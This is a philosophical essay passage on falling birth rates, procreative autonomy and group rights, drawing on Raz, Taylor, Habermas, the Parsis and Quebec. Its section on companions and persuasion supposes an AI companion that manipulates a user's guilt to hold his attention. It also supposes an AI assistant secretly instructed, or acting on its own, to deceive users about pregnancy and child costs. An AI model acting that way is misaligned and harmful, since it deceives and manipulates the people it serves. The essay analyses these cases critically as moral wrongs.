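AI might also remove a safeguard against harmful ideas. Kulveit and colleagues point out that ideas which badly damage the communities that hold them have tended to disappear along with those communities. The Shakers, a Christian sect that requires celibacy, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. But if AI systems wrote and spread most songs, films and advice, an ideal of childlessness could keep spreading no matter how few people were left to follow it.

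This might not happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Voters might also respond early, for instance by taxing machines to pay for family homes. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this kind of solution would make people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. That danger is real and is a reason to protect elections and courts while people still have influence over them, but it does not prove that the policy would fail.

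### When the choice is free

The UN Population Division cites a principle, which governments adopted in Cairo in 1994, that couples and individuals have a basic right to decide freely and responsibly how many children to have and when, and to have "the information, education and means to do so". So a woman is not deciding freely if her doctor lies to her about her fertility or she can't get contraceptives, even if nobody forces her to do anything.

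A choice can be free even if it involves sacrifice or outside influence. A woman who can have either a promotion or a baby, but not both, chooses freely whichever she picks. Her choice is still free if she got her ideas about family life from her parents or from films, because everyone gets such ideas from somewhere. Influence threatens her freedom when it deceives her, or when it exploits a weakness in a way she would reject if she understood it.

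In a 2024 government survey, South Koreans put the ideal number of children at 1.89 on average, more than twice the actual fertility rate. This doesn't show that anybody stopped them from having more, since most people would also ideally like a bigger house and a shorter working week. But the gap is large enough to raise the question of what gets in their way. Even if all South Koreans had their ideal number of children, the country's fertility rate would still be slightly below replacement.

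A birth rate alone isn't enough to tell whether anyone has a complaint. Four countries could each average 0.8 children per woman, one because people's tastes had changed, another because they couldn't afford homes, a third because of AI companions, and the fourth because of deliberate persuasion. All four populations would shrink equally fast, but their people would have quite different complaints.

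### Changed tastes and unaffordable homes

Suppose that people have come to prefer other things to children. They like their jobs and holidays, and a family of four children looks odd to them. *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026) connects its history of falling fertility to research on how norms about family size spread from person to person. A woman may want one child because her friends have one, and they don't violate her rights by influencing her in this way. The same kind of influence led her great-grandmother to want six children, as her neighbours had.

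A modest change in taste can have a large effect on the birth rate, because children come in whole numbers. If a hundred women would have had 180 children, and fifty of them each decide to have one fewer, the rate falls from 1.8 to 1.3 children per woman.

What looks like a preference for fewer children is sometimes a complaint about unfair treatment. After considering smartphones and house prices as explanations for the decline in births, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick settle on changed preferences and norms, "more by elimination than by conviction" (quoted in Sawyer 2026, *New Paper*). They conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap, and that men's role at home has not kept up with women's role outside it. A woman who says she doesn't want a second child may mean that she doesn't want to do all the work again while her husband watches television.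 Her husband is treating her unfairly, and an employer who sacks her for being pregnant violates her rights. But nobody has wronged a woman who doesn't want another child simply because she likes her life as it is.

People might want children but be unable to afford room for them. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *demographic winter is coming* says that in many parts of the world property is already expensive enough to discourage people from having children. The effect on total births is less clear, because high prices make renters poorer but owners richer. AI could make things worse for people without property. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems might outcompete us for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities more expensive even while the economy grows.

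If a data-centre company outbids a couple for a plot of land, neither the company nor the seller has violated the couple's procreative autonomy, which doesn't entitle anyone to a house. The couple have a better complaint against a government that could tax the company and build flats but doesn't. Gheaus argued that adults owe the young enough soil and water to become parents, and the young need housing just as much. The government would be denying them family life to spare the company a moderate expense. The couple would be no better off if homes were scarce only because the sea had flooded half the country, but then they might have nobody to blame.

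In a world like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, it might also be hard to say who was responsible. Millions of automated trades would set prices, ministers would follow advice they didn't understand, and perhaps nobody would have intended the result. But an individualist could blame people who carelessly gave up control of these systems, and anyone who could still change the rules and refused. If no such person exists, then no one has wronged the couple, though they are unlucky.

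### Companions and persuasion

An AI companion is a program that plays the part of a friend or lover. Kulveit and colleagues note that companies already offer AI romantic partners. These programs can show unlimited patience and affection, which most people can't get from other people. There is nothing wrong with using one in itself. An 80-year-old widower who enjoys an hour's conversation with one every evening is better off, and no one is harmed.

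Suppose a company earns money for every minute people spend with its AI companions. Its software tests thousands of messages and finds that one 26-year-old man stays longest if his companion sounds hurt whenever he mentions going out. By 45, he has spent four hours an evening with it, nearly 28,000 hours in total. He always meant to marry and have children, but he has done neither.

The company wanted his attention and may never have thought about whether he had children. It still manipulated him, because it kept his attention by playing on his guilt in a way he didn't understand. One test is how he would have reacted if the company had shown him what its software was designed to maximise, and how. He has little to complain about if he would have shrugged and gone on talking, but the company has wronged him if he would have been horrified.

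The company seems to have violated his right not to be manipulated, and this wrong seems much more serious because it left him without a family. It is less clear that the company violated his procreative autonomy, since he could have gone out on any evening and nothing stopped him from having a family. A company that manipulated a 14-year-old girl in the same way would have even less excuse. The women who might have married him have no complaint of this kind, because he never owed them his companionship.

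Deliberate persuasion differs from drift because someone is trying to reduce births. Suppose the owner of a popular AI system wants the land people live on for his machines, so he writes a book arguing that nobody should have children. If his reasons are honest, he violates no one's rights even if the book convinces everybody, because readers can examine the argument and reject it.

Suppose he instead gives secret instructions to an AI assistant that a billion people consult about their health, money and marriages. It exaggerates the dangers of pregnancy to an anxious woman, and tells a couple in debt that a child would cost them twice the true amount. Each person gets a different answer, so nobody notices the campaign. The owner has deceived these people about a decision that was theirs to make, which violates their procreative autonomy even though he never touches anyone's body. He wrongs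 them even if they are later content to be childless.

Unlike victims of forced sterilisation, these people can recover if they learn the truth in time. A woman who finds out at thirty-two can still have a child, but at fifty she probably can't, so the owner does more damage with every year he stays silent.

An AI system might also start such a campaign without being told to. Anyone who released it carelessly would then be to blame, and so might the system itself if it were a moral agent. If it were not, and its makers had taken every reasonable precaution, people would have suffered something terrible but no one would have wronged them. A government that used the same tricks to make women have more babies would violate the same right as the owner who used them to make women have fewer.

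Several causes could easily contribute to one person's childlessness. A woman of thirty-four might have an expensive flat, an absorbing AI friend and childless human friends, and perhaps no one could say which of these explains why she has no children. She can complain that a company manipulated her without knowing whether that was the reason. But if births would have stayed just as low without the manipulation, the company has wronged many people without being responsible for the end of humanity.

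### A hundred couples

Even people who are perfectly free can bring about an end that none of them wants. Suppose a community consists of a hundred couples, and the next generation will be viable only if at least sixty of them raise children. With fewer, there won't be enough young people to keep the community going. Each couple values its survival at 10, whether or not they are parents themselves. Raising children costs a couple 3, after allowing for the pleasure children bring. What a couple gets depends on what the other ninety-nine do:

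| Other couples raising children | This couple raises children | This couple does not |
|---|---|---|
| 58 or fewer | −3 | 0 |
| 59 | 7 | 0 |
| 60 or more | 7 | 10 |

If nobody else is raising children, a couple that starts loses 3 and saves nothing. So nobody starts, and everyone gets 0. Every couple would prefer that they all raise children, since each would then get 7, but each is already doing the best it can given what the others are doing.

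Hoping that others will join in doesn't help much. On these numbers, a couple gains by having children only if exactly fifty-nine other couples do. The chance of this must be more than 30% to make it worth giving up 3 for a possible gain of 10. If the other couples decide independently and are all equally likely to have children, the chance is never above about 8%, whatever that likelihood is, so couples who can only guess in this way will never find it worthwhile to start.

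The couples need to know which of them will raise children. If sixty couples agree to do it, none of them gains by dropping out, because the community would then fail and they would get 0 instead of 7. The other forty couples get 10, so everyone would rather be one of the forty. If all hundred couples were raising children, any one of them could have done better by leaving it to the rest.

When the community dies out because no couple started having children, it is hard to accuse any of them of wrongdoing, since each can truthfully say that having children would have been a sacrifice that helped no one. So far this is a failure of coordination and not a wrong. But unlike the people in Vinding's world, these couples have lost something they wanted, so they could complain if somebody was at fault.

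Somebody would be at fault if the failure was easy to prevent. Suppose the mayor knows that sixty couples would volunteer at a public meeting, but she doesn't call one because she would rather watch football. Every couple can object that they lost at least 7 so that she could have her evening free. If the couples all know that a meeting would work and none of them will organise it, they wrong one another by refusing to coordinate, rather than by refusing to have children. People who take the thousand-year treatment without first asking for volunteers wrong one another in much the same way.

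Gradual disempowerment could turn a problem that people can solve into one they can't. The mayor might no longer need anyone's vote. The couples might depend on a social network to find one another, and its owner might bury their messages because videos keep people watching for longer. If the owner does this knowingly, he wrongs them all, even though each couple remains free to have a child.

The example is artificial in some ways. A real community doesn't suddenly become viable at the sixtieth family, and most parents have children because they want them, not to save a community. If sixty couples would enjoy family life enough to outweigh its burdens, the problem disappears. But someone who would rather not have children, and would also like humanity to continue, is in much the same position as these couples, because in a world of eight billion people her decision has almost no chance of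 determining whether humanity continues.

Her expectations of other people can still affect her. The sociologist Shin Kyung-ah told The Straits Times that South Korea's rising birth figures may help people feel more positive about having a baby. In the community of a hundred couples, such news might persuade some people that they wouldn't be the only ones starting a family.

### Remedies that leave people free

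The simplest remedy is a conditional pledge. Each couple promises to raise children if at least fifty-nine others promise too. If too few sign, nobody has given anything up. But nobody may enforce the pledge if a woman changes her mind, and some couples will turn out to be infertile. If one couple in ten drops out for either reason, the community needs sixty-seven signatures to expect sixty families.

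Payments can make the burden fairer. Raising children costs the sixty families 180 in total, or 1.8 for each of the hundred couples. If the forty childless couples pay 1.8 each, the community can give each family 1.2, and every couple ends up with 8.2. Everyone is better off than if the community died out or all hundred couples raised children, and the couples who least want children don't have to have any.

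The payment of 1.8 is a fair share of the cost of something these childless couples value at 10, and childless people already pay for schools in much the same way. A couple might object that the payment is really a fine, and so violates their procreative autonomy. That objection would be stronger against a charge of 9, which would bring in far more than the families cost and would mainly serve to make childlessness unbearable.

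So far, paying people to have children has often had disappointing results. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fécondité mondiale* (2026) reports that South Korea spent about $270 billion over sixteen years without stopping the decline. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* reports that Singapore's fertility rate fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025. The government has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood in the 2026 financial year. Geruso and Spears conclude that such policies can greatly change the number of births in a given year without much changing how many children women have over their lives. Births in South Korea have recently risen, but an official quoted in ABC Color's *Corea del Sur acumula dos años de alza en natalidad* (2026) said the statistics couldn't establish a direct link with government policy. Perhaps the payments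 were too small, or money can't make up for a lost career and years of broken sleep.

How a policy affects births also matters. China pays parents 3,600 yuan (about $500) a year for each child under three, which makes it slightly easier for couples to have a child they want. On 1 January 2026 it also introduced a 13% tax on condoms. A tax this small will stop few people from buying them, but any births it causes will happen because people were less able to avoid having a child they didn't want.

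Cheaper homes and better childcare leave everyone free to choose, and people would have reason to want them even if births didn't rise. But they may not be enough to solve the problem of the hundred couples. If robots reduced the cost of raising children from 3 to 1, a couple that started alone would still lose 1, so everyone might still wait for everyone else. A pledge would be much easier to agree on, however, because each couple's fair share of the cost would fall from 1.8 to 0.6.

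If companies manipulate people, the remedy is to stop the manipulation. A government could make companies disclose what their AI companions are designed to maximise, and could ban secret campaigns for or against having children. These rules would protect people whether or not they want children.

Even if the hundred couples do all this, only forty might be willing to sign. Perhaps the others said they valued the community's survival at 10 but discovered, when asked to give up 1.8 for it, that they didn't value it that much. The forty will be bitterly disappointed, but the others had a fair chance to keep the community going and didn't want it enough, which is not a failure to coordinate.

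## A people that is ceasing to have children

Some real communities are in a similar position to the hundred imaginary couples. The Parsis of India descend from Zoroastrians who fled Persia and settled in Gujarat between the eighth and tenth centuries. The Free Press Journal's *Jiyo Parsi Scheme Facilitates 534 Births* puts their population at 89,490 in 1891, 114,791 in 1941 and 57,264 in 2011. Nobody is killing or sterilising them, so if their disappearance would violate a right, that right presumably belongs to the Parsis as a group. Humanity might have a similar right.

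Dinshaw Tamboly, who chairs a Parsi trust, attributes the decline to late marriages, falling birth rates, infertility, a high proportion of single people and marriages outside the community. In 2010 Mumbai recorded 210 Parsi births and 933 deaths, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Parsi Community Is Facing Severe Existential Crisis*. A column in the Hindustan Times, *Can the great decline of the Parsis be stemmed?*, cites a projection of 9,599 Parsis in 2101. An 18% fall each decade from the 2011 figure gives exactly that number, so the projection seems to be only an extension of the recent rate of decline.

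In 2013 the Indian government launched Jiyo Parsi, a scheme that pays for fertility treatment, among other things. A minister told the upper house of parliament that it aimed to stabilise the Parsi population (Rajya Sabha, 2022). By August 2026 the government had spent about 374 million rupees on it, and 534 babies had been born with its help. In IANS's *534 births since 2014-15 reflect success of Jiyo Parsi scheme*, the current minister says independent evaluations found that the scheme had met its target. But The Telegraph's *Calcutta’s Parsi population drops to 347, lowest since 1980s* quotes an official in the same ministry as saying that it had faltered and now had few takers.

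Both could be right, because a scheme can meet a modest target and leave the decline almost unchanged. In the five years to 2025 the scheme helped with 232 births, or about 46 a year. Even if all of them had been in Mumbai and none would have happened otherwise, 46 births a year would have closed only about 6% of the gap between births and deaths there in 2010. Pearl Mistry, who represented the foundation that ran the scheme until 2022–23, said that convincing couples to have more children was "a different ballgame" and would take decades.

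The scheme still benefits couples who wanted a baby and couldn't conceive, whether or not there are any Parsis in 2101. An individualist can therefore support it without supposing that the Parsis have any right as a group.

### Who counts as a Parsi

A people can also shrink because of how it decides who belongs. In 1908 the Bombay High Court limited the definition of a Parsi to people with a Parsi father. According to the Hindustan Times column, more than one in three Parsis now has a spouse from outside the community. Under that definition, only the men among them can have Parsi children.

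Suppose a generation of Parsis consists of 100 men and 100 women. Sixty couples marry within the community, 20 men and 20 women marry outsiders, and the rest stay single. If every couple has two children, there are 200 children, enough to replace that generation, but the community recognises only 160 of them.

The columnist also says families press their daughters to marry only Parsis, the community may bar women who refuse from their parents' last rites, and some women stay single instead. If so, a rule meant to preserve the community means fewer children are born into it. One Parsi woman complained to The Telegraph that a man who marries out can use Jiyo Parsi while a woman who does so can't, although the paper says the treatment is only for couples where both partners are Parsi.

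These women have ordinary individual complaints against the people who punish them for their choice of husband. A community that turns away their children can hardly accuse them of letting it die out.

### Quebec and the freedom to say no

French speakers in Quebec far outnumber Parsis, but they too have worried about disappearing. The philosopher Charles Taylor defends their response in his essay "The Politics of Recognition". Under the laws he describes, French speakers and immigrants may not send their children to English-language schools, and businesses with more than fifty employees must operate in French. Another law banned commercial signs in any language but French. Canada's Supreme Court struck it down, but Quebec kept it in force through a constitutional clause that lets legislatures temporarily override the courts.

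Taylor thinks such laws are partly meant to ensure there will be people who want to speak French. Policies of this kind, he says, "actively seek to create members of the community". He thinks this purpose is missed if the laws are justified by treating French like clean air, as a resource the government keeps available for anyone who wants it. He makes a similar point against the philosopher Will Kymlicka, who defends minority cultures because their members need a secure culture in which to work out how to live. Taylor thinks this may justify helping people alive now, but not securing a culture's survival through indefinite future generations, which is what many French Canadians want.

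Replying to Taylor in the collection *Multiculturalism* (1994), Jürgen Habermas argues that we can't conserve cultures as we conserve species. A culture normally survives by convincing the people who grow up in it that it is worth continuing. A state can give them the chance to continue it, but can't guarantee that they will without taking away their freedom to refuse. Habermas adds that the point of protecting a way of life is to secure recognition for the people who live it.

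Taylor thinks there are limits to what a culture may do to survive. He distinguishes fundamental liberties, which nobody should ever infringe, from less important ones, such as choosing the language of a shop sign. Freedom from forced pregnancy is surely a fundamental liberty. Quebec's language laws also create French speakers from children who would exist anyway. So Taylor's defence of these laws doesn't support forcing anyone to have a baby.

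Habermas's argument also applies differently to humanity than to a culture. Forcing people to continue a culture tends to defeat its own purpose, since a poet who writes in French only to stay out of prison does little to keep French culture alive. But a government could keep the human species going by forcing people to have children, much as a zoo can breed pandas, so Habermas can't say that guaranteeing survival is impossible. He would have to rely on his moral point, that we protect a way of life for the sake of its members and shouldn't sacrifice their freedom to it.

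### A right that people hold together

Habermas thinks that individual rights, including a right to belong to a culture, make collective rights unnecessary. The philosopher Joseph Raz thinks that some rights really are collective, although he bases them entirely on the interests of individuals. In *The Morality of Freedom* he gives three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* quotes in full. In simpler words, a group has a collective right if:

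1. People's interests justify putting somebody under a duty.
2. They have these interests as members of the group, in a public good, and the right is a right to that good.
3. No single member's interest in the good would be enough to justify the duty.

A public good is available to every member of the group, and one member can enjoy it without leaving less for the others. The encyclopedia gives the example of a city where heavy traffic endangers pedestrians. One pedestrian's safety may not be enough to oblige the city to build a network of walkways, but the safety of all of them may be, in which case they would have a right as a group that none of them has individually.

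A right of this kind is "theirs", whereas on what the encyclopedia calls the corporate conception, the group itself holds the right, so it is "its" right. A university, for instance, can own a library even though its students change every year. Seymour (2025), in *Individual and Collective Rights*, prefers the corporate view of peoples and complains that moral individualism functions as a religious principle in Raz's thinking.

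This is a fair challenge to anyone who simply assumes individualism, but Raz gives reasons for basing the claims of groups on individuals. In his essay *Multiculturalism*, he accepts that cultural groups have a life of their own but argues that they matter morally because of what they do for people. A culture provides the careers and relationships that people choose between, helps parents and children understand each other, and contributes to people's sense of who they are. He concludes that a state shouldn't try to sustain a culture that can no longer perpetuate itself, for example because the vast majority of its young people want to assimilate.

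The Parsis may not have reached this point. Some of those who marry outside the community would presumably like to bring up Parsi children. One young woman in Mumbai who wants to live among Parsis may have no right to make the government spend millions on her behalf, but tens of thousands of people like her might together have a right to some help.

That right would weaken as the community shrank, because Raz's conditions depend on adding interests together. Other things being equal, 9,599 Parsis would have a weaker claim than 57,264, though they would be much closer to disappearing. Similarly, the last thousand human beings would have a weaker collective right to humanity's survival than today's eight billion.

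A contractualist has a more basic objection to Raz's third condition, because she doesn't add different people's complaints together. She may not need to add them to justify the walkways. If the walkways cost each taxpayer a few pounds, one pedestrian who would otherwise die has a stronger complaint than any single taxpayer. But if each person would be only slightly sorry to see humanity end, a contractualist can't add up their regrets to establish a right.

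Despite its name, Raz's collective right is a person-based ground for humanity to continue, although it requires adding people's interests together. Only a corporate right would be a collective ground.

### Measures intended to prevent births

International law protects some groups against people who would stop them having children. Article II(d) of the 1948 Genocide Convention covers "imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group". To count as genocide, the measures must be intended to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, as such, in whole or in part. They can count even if nobody dies, and private individuals can be guilty as well as officials and rulers.

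In its 1998 Akayesu judgment, the international tribunal for Rwanda gave forced sterilisation, forced birth control, separation of the sexes and bans on marriage as examples of measures intended to prevent births within a group. It added that such measures can also be mental, as when threats or trauma lead members of the group not to have children.

The clause is still narrow. Nobody imposes anything on a Parsi couple who would rather have one child than three. A developer who builds flats too small for families may reduce births, but that isn't his purpose. Even a cruel limit on family size isn't genocide if the government doesn't intend to destroy the group. The Convention also doesn't require any member of a group to have children, so a group can't use it against a woman who prefers to have none.

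A defender of corporate rights might say that only a right held by the group itself can explain why this crime is special. Suppose a government sterilises 57,264 people chosen at random from the whole of India. This would violate as many people's bodies as sterilising every Parsi, but sterilising every Parsi seems worse.

An individualist can explain most of the difference. The random victims can still live among younger people who share their language and customs, while the Parsis can't. Parsis too old to have children would also see their community die, and other Indians might fear that their own group would be next. We would need to add a further wrong to the Parsi people itself only if the crime still seemed worse when nobody minded any of this. I think many people would be unsure whether it did.

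Humanity isn't a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, so someone who sterilised the entire world might argue that this wasn't genocide because he wasn't targeting any such group as such. He would still be guilty of terrible crimes, since enforced sterilisation can be a crime against humanity under the statute of the International Criminal Court. But it would be perverse if sterilising everyone didn't count as genocide when sterilising a single people did.

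### What humanity could claim

Humanity's survival fits Raz's conditions quite well, as long as people want it. Nobody can provide it for one person and withhold it from another, and one person can value it without leaving less for anyone else. One person's interest in it could hardly oblige a company to give up its plans, but the interests of billions might.

Humanity's lack of a government or common culture doesn't matter for this purpose. In *Group rights and shared interests*, Adina Preda points out that individualist accounts of group rights, like Raz's, treat stamp collectors and nations alike, as collections of people with a shared interest. She is criticising these accounts, but this feature makes it easier for humanity to qualify.

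The most plausible group right would forbid anyone to engineer humanity's decline. Individual rights already forbid sterilising people or secretly using an AI assistant to frighten them out of having children. A group right could also cover harms too small to give any individual much of a complaint. Suppose a hundred AI companies buy land near cities, and each raises the price of a family home by half a per cent. No couple could reasonably demand that one company stop over half a per cent. But together the companies raise prices by more than 60 per cent, and would-be parents as a group could demand a limit on how much land the companies buy. If the AI systems were moral agents, they would have to respect this limit too. Otherwise the duty would fall on their owners.

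The right might also include the conditions for bringing up children, such as homes, maternity wards and schools. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Denise Réaume thinks that groups can have rights to participatory goods, such as a shared language, which people can enjoy only with others. These rights require outsiders not to interfere and perhaps to provide resources. Réaume doesn't think they allow a group to coerce its reluctant members. Coercion would demand too much of them, and some of these goods are good only if people take part willingly.

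All human beings are members of humanity, so a right against the human owner of an AI company is a right against a fellow member. But here Réaume needs to distinguish between leaving people alone and making them take part. The owner can respect the right by giving up some profit, whereas if the group required a woman to have a child, she would have to give up control of her own body.

Raz's conditions alone don't exclude such a requirement. Suppose that humanity's survival is worth as much to each of eight billion people as an extra week of life. Those weeks add up to about 153 million years. If five million women each had to have two children to keep humanity going, the total would come to about thirty years for each of them. Two unwanted pregnancies would be a terrible burden, but someone who only added up interests might conclude that thirty years outweighed it.

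Raz could avoid this conclusion by appealing to his view that groups matter because they support individual freedom. It would be strange to defend a group on that basis and then let it force its members to have children. A woman's interest in controlling her body is important enough to give her a right that limits what any group may demand of her, so a group right can oblige people to build nurseries but not to have children.

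### Could the living give the right up?

People who have a right can usually waive it. If everyone in the contented world is happy for humanity to end, they seem to have waived any right to its survival. On Raz's account, they may have no right to waive, since the right exists only if people have an interest in the good it protects. If 1% of them still want humanity to continue, the other 99% can't waive the right on their behalf. The 1% might be numerous enough to have a collective right to be helped.

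Waiver is harder to understand if humanity itself holds the right. According to the choice theory of rights, only beings that can make choices can have rights. Preda, who accepts this theory, concludes that a group can have rights as a group only if it has a procedure for making decisions together. Humanity has no such procedure, so on her view it couldn't have a right to survive, let alone waive one. According to the interest theory, humanity could have the right without being able to waive it, much as a baby can have rights it can't waive.

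Someone might therefore say that humanity includes past and future people, and that the living can't give up what belongs to all of them. People often think of nations this way. For example, we may think that Greeks alive today shouldn't demolish the Parthenon, because it also belongs to Greeks not yet born. But if everyone stops having children, there will be no future people whose right the living have given away.

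Some past people certainly wanted humanity to continue. But more than 100 billion people have died, so if their wishes counted equally with ours, they could outvote us on almost everything. The present members of a chess club founded in 1890 may close it without considering what its founders would have wanted. The dead may have claims based on sacrifices they made for posterity, but those claims belong to particular people and don't depend on a right held by humanity.

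A defender of the corporate view could reply that humanity is more than its past, present and future members, so it keeps its right even if none of them objects to its ending. The encyclopedia describes a view that would support this, on which a group can have value independent of what it contributes to its members' well-being. But the reply then rests on the group's value, as Frick's argument rests on humanity's final value, and it isn't clear what the right adds.

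Even so, the living might do wrong by letting humanity end. In *Right‐Based Moralities* (1986), a chapter of *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz argues that some fundamental moral duties don't derive from rights.

### When other people remain

When a people ends, other people remain. If the last Parsi died in 2150, thousands of people in Mumbai might still have a Parsi great-grandmother. Some of them might study her religion or regret that nobody had taught it to them, and they could blame the people who had excluded her children. After the last human death, no one would be left to miss or rediscover anything. The end of humanity is a greater loss in this respect, but nobody would be left to complain about what they had failed to inherit.

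A people can also end without anyone dying childless. If all young Quebeckers switched to English and had large families, French-speaking Quebec would disappear even as the province's population grew. Habermas can defend their freedom to leave their culture partly because there are others for them to join, whereas nobody can leave humanity for another species. If everyone decided against having children, they would all still be human, and humanity would end only because nobody new was born.

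The interests of outsiders can also be a reason for a people to survive. According to the encyclopedia, Raz holds that a group's right to its culture can rest partly on the interests of people outside the group. Other Indians may value the Parsis' festivals and charities and want the community to last. Humanity has no human outsiders who could take this kind of interest in it.

If artificial minds with interests of their own came to own most of the land and do most of the work, humans would be a minority living among them, and humanity would be much more like the Parsis than it is now. Humans could then ask the majority for land, schools and freedom from interference. The artificial minds might want humans to survive because they enjoyed human company or human books. They could offer people money and help to have children, as India offers the Parsis, but wanting humans to survive would give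 them no more right than anyone else to insist that people have children.
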